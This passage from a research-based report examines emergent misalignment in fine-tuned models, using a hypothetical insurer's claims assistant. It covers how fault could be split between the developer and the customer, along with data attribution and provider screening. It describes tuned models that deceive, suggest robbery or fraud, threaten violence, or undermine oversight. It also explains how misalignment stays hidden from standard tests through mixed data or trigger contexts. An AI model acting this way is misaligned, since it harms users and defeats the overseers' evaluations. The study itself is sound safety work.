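The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the headline rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, of the several models the original team tested, the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

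Later tests showed that a stated good purpose gave some protection, but how much depended on the model and the conversation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they put the same questions inside a message that resembled the training data, in which the user was preparing materials for a class and had a legitimate purpose, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, so the wording of the message did not cause the increase by itself. GPT-4o trained on the educational set reached only 0.3%.

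### Other data that causes it

Training on flawed code is unusual, but other bad data has the same effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated questions in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they made one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers, with 6,000 questions in each. They trained GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 questions.

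Training on every set of wrong answers produced emergent misalignment, and more of it than training on insecure code did, while training on correct answers produced none. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is less likely to catch, produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and fraud when asked for ways to make money quickly.

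A customer's training file is more likely to contain some errors than to be wrong throughout. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, and when 75% of the code examples were bad. An insurer whose file contained a few mistaken replies would be well below both levels, although Wang and colleagues caution against treating them as minimums.

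Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment even when no individual training example is harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect from training on answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A reviewer would notice that the answers were odd but would have little reason to consider them dangerous.

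A model trained on text written by another model can pick up that model's traits from hidden signals in the text, even when the content has no apparent connection to them. This is called *subliminal learning*, and even a careful review of the data does not reveal it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways that harmless or unrelated data can induce misalignment. It probably does not apply to the insurer, whose staff wrote their own replies, but it would be a concern if the insurer had used an AI model to write or rewrite the examples.

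Training with rewards can misalign a model, as training on examples can. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers or insecure code. Misalignment grew as training continued, although no one showed the model a bad answer to copy. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, so safety training seems to have given some protection. Safety training gave no clear protection when they trained GPT-4o on examples.

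Few customers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but a badly designed grader can reward cheating. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, they found more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight, but not broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which rewarding cheating produced weak or no misalignment in two Qwen3 models. The evidence for reward-based tuning is therefore more mixed than the evidence for training on bad examples.

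These results leave it uncertain whether emergent misalignment explains the advice about mould. The insurer's replies were written in good faith, and training on correct answers did not cause misalignment in controlled tests, but those answers came from an AI model. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless data written by people, it became mildly incoherent and misaligned within five to ten training steps. That experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, although the incoherence makes it hard to separate misalignment from general damage to the model.

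Tuning may also have reduced the assistant's general knowledge. Han and Takahashi found that general knowledge and reasoning fell by an average of 8.5 to 13.4 points across their four families of tuned models, more than the average change in safety in every family. A model that can no longer identify which cleaning products react with each other can give dangerous advice without any broader change in its behaviour. The base model might also have made the same mistake, and one conversation is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

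### Competing explanations

The leading explanation is that training on bad examples strengthens something like a harmful character that the model already had. A language model's original training includes a great deal of text by and about unpleasant people, from which it learns to write as they do. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls these characters "personas".

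Wang and colleagues looked for internal patterns that influence misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, or *features* (2.1 million in this case). They measured which features became more active after training on bad data, selected 1,000 candidates, and artificially strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed. Ten features had a particularly strong influence on misalignment. The most influential one is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

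Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature themselves. In their account, a model that writes in the voice of a harmful character is more likely to produce the bad answers in the file, so strengthening that character lowers the training penalty. The character also affects answers on every other subject, which the penalty does not measure.

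Others have since found similar features in open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rates back almost to normal. They traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training on bad data also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar effect and finds that reactivating some of the weakened features can restore good behaviour. Misalignment may therefore involve losing a helpful character as well as gaining a harmful one.

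Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model switches to a different character. They trained six models on various combinations of four harmful datasets, 12 combinations in all, and tested them with 822 prompts from real conversations. Before training, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the base model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always decreased with distance. In the base models it was close to zero, at −0.07.

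They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal changes varied with the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was very similar to the one for bad financial advice, but had almost no similarity to the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made the misalignment worse. If both datasets had activated the same general harmful character, removing its direction should have reduced misalignment in both models.

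The two accounts are partly compatible, because particular features can control misalignment while the training data determines which of them become stronger and where they have an effect. But the insurer should expect different problems under each. If training switched the assistant to a harmful character, any subject could be affected. On Li and colleagues' account, the most exposed questions are those that resemble the training data, and a policyholder's request for help with mould may look quite similar to a request for help with a stolen car. Li and colleagues could measure this before training, but doing so requires access to the base model's internal activity, which the customer of a hosted service does not have.

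Researchers also disagree about whether emergent misalignment is mainly the loss of earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which fits that idea, though they acknowledge that such models might just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the normal version, which is hard to explain if lost safety training is the main cause.

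### How easily it can be reversed

Emergent misalignment can be easy to correct. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it again on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

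Dubiński and colleagues showed that the misalignment left after corrective training can be hard to detect. They trained misaligned versions of GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then looked almost normal on the standard questions. When instructed to answer in the format of a Python string, which resembled the original training data, they gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. The rate was still only 0.41%, so the corrective training had removed most of the misalignment.

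Mixing good examples into the original file hid far more of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on files that combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the file was insecure code. With the Python instruction, the rate reached 22.3% when only 20% of the file was insecure code.

Training on recipes gave a similar result. In one file, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o trained on this file gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Someone investigating the insurer's assistant should therefore repeat the whole conversation about the stolen car, because asking only about mould might not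 reproduce the fault.

Correction may also be harder in other kinds of model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. After harmful training, the model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and a judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, its answer was relevant but judgmental and stereotyped, and scored 55. This single example shows that corrective training can leave a model only partly repaired.

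### The same data in different base models

Base models trained on identical files have produced very different results. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 unfinished sentences. In one, the speaker had been betrayed by someone they trusted. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

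Comparing the two versions isolates the effect well because it removes any change that programming data causes by itself. GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Among the open-weight models, only the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so consistently. Three others showed a significant effect in one training run but not in another.

Llama-3.1-70B was one of the inconsistent models. Schreiber and Goldstein scored alignment from 0 to 10. In one run, the insecure version scored 0.99 points below the secure one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other, it scored 2.06 points below, which was a significant difference. The runs differed only in their random seed, a number that controls random choices during training. A customer and a provider could therefore repeat a training job, changing only the seed, and get a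 noticeably different model.

Bad medical advice had a much more uniform effect, causing misalignment in all 12 of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it. This is probably partly because their test also includes questions about safety and harm. Larger models still deteriorated more. The base model therefore matters most when the training data is only loosely related to the behaviour being tested, such as when a model trained on claims letters is asked about cleaning products.

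Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is how often the base model showed the behaviour and *r*′ is how often the tuned model did. If a base model is deceptive in 60% of its answers and the tuned version in 80%, the result is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the model has moved halfway from its starting rate to the worst possible rate. The table gives the average over all behaviours and datasets, along with the change in scores on general ability tests. The last number in each model's name is its approximate number of weights in billions.

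| Base model | Average increase in bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Training on the same files of bad answers, with the same settings, greatly changed one model's safety behaviour but hardly affected Qwen3.8-27B, so the bad answers alone were not enough to cause the change. They were necessary, though, because versions trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no increase in unsafe behaviour.

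The exact ranking is less certain. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure the kind of variation between runs that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its high score. Qwen3.8-27B may not be inherently safer. It has an unusual design, and the adapters left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. The same data might have a larger effect with another training method, and on a hosted service the provider normally chooses the method.

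Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The disagreement may come partly from the models they chose. The pattern in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code results depends on models with more than 200 billion weights, while the largest model in the other study had 70 billion. Neither study gives customers a reliable way to predict how a particular model will respond to training.

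A low overall score can also hide a specific problem. Gemma-4-31B had an average increase of only 0.079, but its score for deception was 0.425. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused no misaligned answers on Betley's original eight questions, averaged across all eight models, but did increase discrimination. An insurer that saw only the overall score could choose a base model that seemed safe and end up with an assistant that misled policyholders.

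Training settings also affect how misaligned a model becomes. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open-weight models during training and found that most of the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on other tasks. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They had no intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its *learning rate*, the size of each change to the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task.

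## Deciding who is at fault when a tuned model behaves unsafely

Arguments about fault for a tuned model usually mix three questions: what caused the behaviour, who could have foreseen it, and who could have prevented it most easily. The answers may point to different companies. The insurer's claims letters may have helped produce the advice about cleaning products, even though nobody at the insurer had reason to expect it. The developer may have known that tuning can have such effects but never seen the letters.

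The paper *Responsibility and blame* mathematically defines responsibility, which depends on what a person caused, and blame, which also depends on what they knew. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have broken it, so each thrower is responsible to degree 1/2. A person's blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed.

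Suppose the developer and the insurer would each be responsible to degree 1/2 if tuning made the assistant dangerous. If the developer had estimated the chance of this at 20% and the insurer at 1%, their degrees of blame would be 0.1 and 0.005. Ignorance lowers blame under this definition, so it is also necessary to ask what each company should have known.

### A causal test with four models

An investigator can look for the cause by comparing the customer's tuned model with three others. One is a different base model trained on the customer's file, another is the original base model trained on a different file, and the third uses a different base model and a different file. All four are trained with the same settings and tested on the same questions.

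The table below shows invented figures for the percentage of test answers that were harmful. The "robust" base is a model that tuning changes very little, and the "neutral" file pairs the customer's prompts with answers that reviewers have found harmless.

| | Neutral data | Customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Robust base | 0% | 1% |
| Original base | 1% | 20% |

The rate of harmful answers rises by one percentage point if only the base changes, from robust to original, and by one point if only the data changes, from neutral to the customer's. If the two effects simply added up, both changes together would give 2% harmful answers. The actual rate is 20%, so the interaction effect is 20 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 18 points.

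Domingues and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test, comparing eight base models. They also trained versions on good answers, which ruled out the test questions as the cause, since questions that provoked bad behaviour by themselves would have affected those versions too. They recorded refusals separately. Anyone testing the claims assistant should do the same, because a base model that refused to discuss mould at all would score 0% but be little use to a policyholder.

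The size of an interaction depends on how one measures it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. By subtraction, the interaction is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 cases. By ratios, there is no interaction, because smoking multiplies the rate by four whether or not people drink. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, guidance for medical researchers, describes both measures and notes that neither points to a particular mechanism. Subtraction is more useful for deciding fault because it counts extra harmful answers, each of which could injure someone.

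Rothman and Greenland also use these rates to show that shares of causation need not add up to 100%. Among people who smoke and drink, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking, because the rate would fall from 12 to 3 without it. By the same reasoning, 67% are attributable to alcohol. Some cases needed both causes, so they count toward both percentages. In the invented example, replacing either the base model or the customer's file would have prevented 19 of every 20 harmful answers, so 95% of the harm is attributable to each.

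Rothman and Greenland's example of yellow shanks shows how two observers can disagree about the cause without either making a mistake. Certain strains of fowl develop this trait, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while one who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds it two kinds of corn will attribute the trait to diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. Similarly, a developer that tunes one base model on a thousand customers' files will tend to blame the files, and a customer that tries its file on several base models will tend to blame the base.

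### Splitting the interaction effect

A court or the people drafting a contract may still need a number for each party's contribution to the unsafe behavior. They can use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The calculation starts with a robust base model and neutral data, then swaps in the original base model and the customer's data one at a time and records how much each adds to the unsafe behavior. Each party's number is the average of what its component adds over the two possible orders.

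| Order | Points added by the original base | Points added by the customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Base first, then data | 1 | 19 |
| Data first, then base | 19 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

Each party's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction, or 1 + 18/2 = 10 points. The shares are equal because the separate effects are equal and the method always halves the interaction. Equal shares do not show equal blame, because the split would still be 10 points each if the insurer had falsified its replies or if the developer had hidden a warning that its own tests had produced.

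The split also depends on the reference point. If the customer's data had produced 12% harmful answers on the robust base instead of 1%, the developer's share would be 4.5 points and the customer's 15.5, although neither company had acted differently. Lawyers could also avoid the averaging by choosing a starting point that favors their client. The developer's lawyer could take the original base as given and show that the customer's file raised the rate from 1% to 20%, while the customer's lawyer could take the file as given and show that the choice of base raised the rate by the same amount.

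In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply the method to damages that several wrongdoers have caused together. They propose that each wrongdoer should pay at least the damage they would have caused alone and at most the additional damage that resulted from their involvement. In the invented example, each company could therefore bear from 1 to 19 points. A judge can choose a split within that range by weighting the parties differently for negligence or misconduct. If the judge weighted the developer's conduct twice as heavily as the customer's, the developer would bear 12 of the 18 shared points and the customer 6, for totals of 13 and 7.

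The causal evidence therefore sets only wide limits on each company's share of fault, and the rest depends on how the companies behaved. Ferey and Dehez's method divides money, so applying it to rates of harmful answers also assumes that every harmful answer does equal damage. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* uses Shapley values to compare the barriers people face when they challenge automated decisions, and it presents its shares as an allocation and "not as a causal claim". The shares of fault calculated here should be read the same way.

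### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The test with four models measures the effect of the customer's file as a whole. *Influence methods* estimate how much each example in the file contributed to a harmful answer. Each training example moves the model's weights in some direction, and an influence method compares that direction with the one that would make the harmful answer more likely.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, and moving them in the direction *h* = (1, −1) makes the harmful answer more likely. A training example that moves the weights by *g* = (0.3, 0.1) scores *h* · *g* = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it probably contributed to the harm. An example that moves them by (0.1, 0.4) scores −0.3, so it probably counteracted it.

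These calculations used to be practical only for small files. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples of a public training set, Tulu 3, in about an hour on eight H100 chips, saving time by using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. When they trained models without the 20% of examples most closely linked to unsafe answers, one type of automated attack succeeded up to 22% less often. This worked better than having an AI model read the examples and remove those that looked unsafe. Many of the examples their method removed seemed innocent, such as arithmetic problems told as stories.

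The signal was much weaker in some models than in others. Reddy and colleagues took two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples for each. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model (chance would be 50%).

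Retraining the model without the supposedly influential examples is a more direct check. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. All the examples were bad advice, so the scores reflected a difference among them that the label "bad" does not capture.

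Training on a random 5% of the file misaligned the model about as much as training on all of it. Removing any single example would therefore probably not have changed the result, so looking for one example as the cause would be a mistake.

Which examples matter most also depends on the base model. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. An example that does a lot of damage in one model may therefore do little in another. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not explain why particular examples matter or how different types of example interact.

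Other recent tests give reasons for caution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. This matters for a file of claims letters, which probably contains many similar replies. Changing how the methods score individual words improved results by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the weakness may be fixable.

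Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* and found little agreement between those that rely on different kinds of information, such as training directions and the wording of documents. An expert witness could therefore choose the method that best suited a client. Retraining would help settle such a disagreement, but it can take a lot of computing time. Checking the influence scores this way took about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

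Even a perfect influence method could not divide fault between the insurer and the developer. It ranks the examples in the insurer's file while holding the base model fixed, so it can trace unsafe behavior only to the insurer's data. The ranking could help the insurer remove the most damaging letters, but it cannot show whether another base model would have stayed safe after training on them.

### Competing views of who should answer

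The simplest rule, that whoever modifies a model is responsible for the result, gives a good reason to hold the insurer responsible for some of the harm, but not all of it. The insurer decided to tune the model, selected the letters and expected to profit from the assistant. The rule would also make it clear to an injured policyholder whom to sue. But the insurer could modify the model only through a service the developer designed and sold for that purpose, and in the invented example, a robust base model tuned the same way would have given harmful answers only 1% of the time.

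The insurer could reply that the developer sold a model whose safety was fragile. The developer advertised tuning as a use of the product, so safety that does not survive ordinary tuning has failed in normal use. Domingues and colleagues' results partly support this argument, since the same files changed some models far more than others. The developer's best answer is that the model was safe when delivered and that nobody knows how to guarantee safety after every possible change. A more robust model might also be worse at the customer's task. This is a good defence against a claim that the developer should have guaranteed safety, but it is much less convincing if the developer knew its model was unusually fragile and sold tuning anyway.

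The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took a different approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, which is a reason to place the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Suppose the developer could build an automatic safety test for tuned models for $50,000, or $50 for each of 1,000 customers, while a customer would have to spend $4,000 to build its own. The developer could then provide this general test more cheaply. But the insurer might be able to restrict its assistant to insurance questions for $500, whereas the developer would first have to study the insurer's business.

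The cheapest avoider therefore depends on the precaution, and a tuned model may need several. If the developer bore the whole loss, the insurer would have less reason to restrict the assistant, and if the insurer bore it, the developer would have less reason to build the test. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* argues that a Shapley split gives every injurer the right incentive to take care, mainly because the injurers together compensate the victim in full. A court would need to estimate what would have happened without each party's contribution, but it would not have to identify the cheapest avoider.

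Holding both companies jointly liable fits the interaction effect well, because those 18 points of harm would not have occurred without both the base model and the data. It also protects the victim, since under joint and several liability Ned could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money. Some versions of the rule protect victims less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, describes one with a 51% threshold. A victim who lost $100,000 can recover all of it from a company that is 51% at fault, but only $50,000 from one that is 50% at fault. A court that mistook an equal Shapley split for equal fault could therefore leave the policyholder with only half her compensation if the other company was insolvent.

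The main objection to joint responsibility is that each company may wait for the other to take precautions. CoSAI insists on one accountable party per activity for much the same reason. But joint liability determines who pays after an injury, so the companies could still assign each test to one of them while both remain liable to the victim and settle the final shares between themselves. A company with money might end up paying for an insolvent partner, but that seems fairer than leaving the loss with the policyholder, who had no say in choosing either company.

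### Foreseeability and the duty to warn

What a company should have foreseen depends partly on when it sold the tuning. A developer that sold tuning in early 2023 could plausibly have believed that harmless training data was safe. That belief became harder to defend later that year, after Qi and colleagues showed otherwise. In 2025, researchers also reported emergent misalignment. A developer selling tuning in December 2026 should know about both risks.

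The insurer, by contrast, can reasonably be expected to understand claims and its policyholders, but not to follow machine learning research. Most customers will learn about these risks only if the provider tells them, so publishing a research paper does not warn them.

Fault also depends on how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. A sensible test is whether they could have foreseen the kind of harm, which here is dangerous advice on a subject outside the training data. The developer could have foreseen this from published research. Nobody could have predicted the exact conversation about a stolen car and bathroom mould, so a test that strict would excuse everyone. Requiring only a vague sense that something might go wrong would be too loose, because no one would be excused.

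More specific predictions may become possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before tuning, and used it to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how safely the tuned model answered different questions. The rest depended on other factors, including the training data. Their method isn't accurate enough to clear a tuned model for use, but it could help a developer decide which subjects to test first. As such methods improve, providers will find it harder to justify giving customers only a general warning.

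CoSAI expects model providers to publish disclosures about vulnerabilities and keep them up to date. For a tuning service, a useful warning would state that tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety and change its behavior on unrelated subjects. It would also describe how the base model behaved after tuning on standard datasets and recommend tests for the customer to run. A line in the terms of service saying that AI can make mistakes provides none of this information. The customer needs it before choosing a base model, and needs an update if the provider learns something important after the assistant is in use.

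A warning should shift responsibility only for precautions the customer can take. After a clear warning, the insurer could test the assistant on household hazards or restrict it to insurance questions, but it could not repair the weights. The developer also should not be able to substitute a warning for a cheap fix. If an automatic test costs $50 per customer, it is better for the developer to run it for all 1,000 customers than to tell them that testing might be useful.

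### Applying the tests to the insurer

An investigator would start by repeating the policyholder's whole conversation with the untuned base model and with each of the four tuned combinations. Each needs many repetitions, because a model that gives the dangerous advice 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never giving it in 100 attempts and a 5% chance of never giving it in 300. The investigator should also train each combination several times with different random seeds, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the seed alone could noticeably change the result.

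| Result | Most likely cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned base gives the advice just as often | The base model | The developer answers for the error, and the insurer for failing to catch it |
| The original base gives it after tuning on either file | The base model's fragility or the training method | The developer has more to answer for |
| Both base models give it after training on the insurer's file | The insurer's data | The insurer has more to answer for |
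| Only the original base with the insurer's file gives it | The interaction | The split depends on foresight and precautions |

An interaction is plausible even though the insurer's staff wrote their replies in good faith. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. An influence method might identify the claims letters that contributed most, but this would not show that the employees who wrote them had done anything wrong.

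If the cause is an interaction, each company had some of the knowledge needed to foresee the accident. The developer should have known that tuning could affect unrelated subjects, but had no particular reason to think of mould. The insurer did not know how tuning affects a model, but it could easily have guessed that policyholders would mention problems in their homes. It could also have limited the assistant to insurance questions, which required no knowledge of emergent misalignment.

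If the developer sold the service without a warning, it should bear the larger share of the fault, because the insurer had little reason to test the assistant on household chemicals. If the developer explained the risk and recommended suitable tests, but the insurer skipped them, the insurer should bear the larger share. With the invented rates and a two-to-one weighting for conduct, the insurer would bear 7 of the 20 points without a warning and 13 if it ignored one.

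## What the provider can check

How much blame the developer deserves also depends on what it could have found out. On a hosted service it receives the insurer's file, runs the training, holds the tuned model and handles the conversations with policyholders, so it has several chances to catch a problem. In a log that an OpenAI customer posted in a support forum, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the service validated the customer's files in seven seconds and began training three seconds later. About 47 minutes later, it created the tuned model and started testing it against OpenAI's usage policies. The test kept stopping with an internal error, and the job failed after the third attempt, although the log contained no sign that the model had broken a policy.

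### Screening the training file

Before training starts, automated filters look for prohibited content in the customer's file. Each filter is usually a model that scores every example for several types of harm and flags those above a threshold. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* names four types: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the filter finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which types it found and does not charge for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

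Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, built a filter and measured its errors. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a safety-trained model and recorded its internal activity for each prompt as a list of numbers. They then subtracted the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, *R*. The filter computes the *cosine similarity* between *R* and each new prompt's list, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, and removes the prompt if the similarity is above a threshold. In a toy example with two numbers per prompt, *R* = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0, the filter removes a prompt at (0.8, 0.6) (similarity 0.8) and keeps one at (−0.6, 0.8) (similarity −0.6).

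They tested the filter on files that mixed harmful prompts with four kinds of harmless ones.

| Harmless part of the file | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 100% | 2.3% |
| Film-review sentiment | 99.9% | 4.7% |
| News classification | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Everyday instructions | 99.9% | 23.0% |

The filter missed almost no harmful prompts, but it wrongly flagged many harmless everyday instructions. From a file of 1,000 everyday instructions, 100 of them harmful, it would remove all or nearly all of the harmful ones and about 207 harmless ones. The insurer's letters are more like everyday instructions than school mathematics, so the filter could needlessly remove a good part of the insurer's file.

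The detection rates are also inflated, because the harmful prompts came from the same public collection as the filter's training prompts. Ham and colleagues therefore tested the filter on other collections and compared it with two widely used filters. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, and is 100% for a perfect filter. Their filter scored between 79.8% and 93.4% across five collections. OpenAI's public moderation service scored between 44.4% and 81.0%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 between 9.3% and 89.7%. Because scores vary this much between collections, a single error rate for a filter means little unless we know what was in the file.

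Customers have reported two further problems. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a Microsoft customer reports that the filter rejected violent examples her organisation needed to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change its content filters for deployed models, but the approval did not cover training. An insurer could have the same problem, since claims letters describe assaults, fires and road accidents. The second problem is that customers cannot always reproduce the provider's verdict. The forum post *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe even though its public moderation model flagged none of the examples. These are single, unconfirmed reports, so they show that such cases occur but not how often.

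A more accurate filter would still miss much of the data that changes behaviour, because it looks for prohibited content in individual examples. Ham and colleagues' filter examines only prompts, so it would probably have passed the data in the insecure-code experiments, where the prompts were ordinary requests for programming help. A filter that also examined the answers would need to recognise security flaws or subtly wrong advice about cars, neither of which fits Microsoft's four types of harm. Subliminal learning leaves no visible sign in the text. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, warned in 2024 that people can also deliberately write training data that passes a filter and still weakens a model's safeguards.

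A filter can check even less when a model is trained by reward, because the model writes the answers after the screening. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the company screens both the training and the test file when the customer starts a job, and that a file that has passed can be reused without delay. But the same file can be harmless for one base model and damaging for another, so passing once does not show that the file is safe for the next model the customer trains on it.

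### Safeguards during training

The provider can also change the training procedure. Hossain and colleagues group the safeguards by whether they apply before the customer's data arrives, during training on it, or after training, to repair the model.

A provider can mix safety examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals, into the customer's training file. Training then penalizes the model if it stops refusing.

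The other limits how far training can move the model. Suppose a toy model has one weight, which starts at 1, and the customer's examples fit best when it reaches 3. The provider adds a second term to the penalty:

penalty = (*w* − 3)² + *λ*(*w* − 1)²

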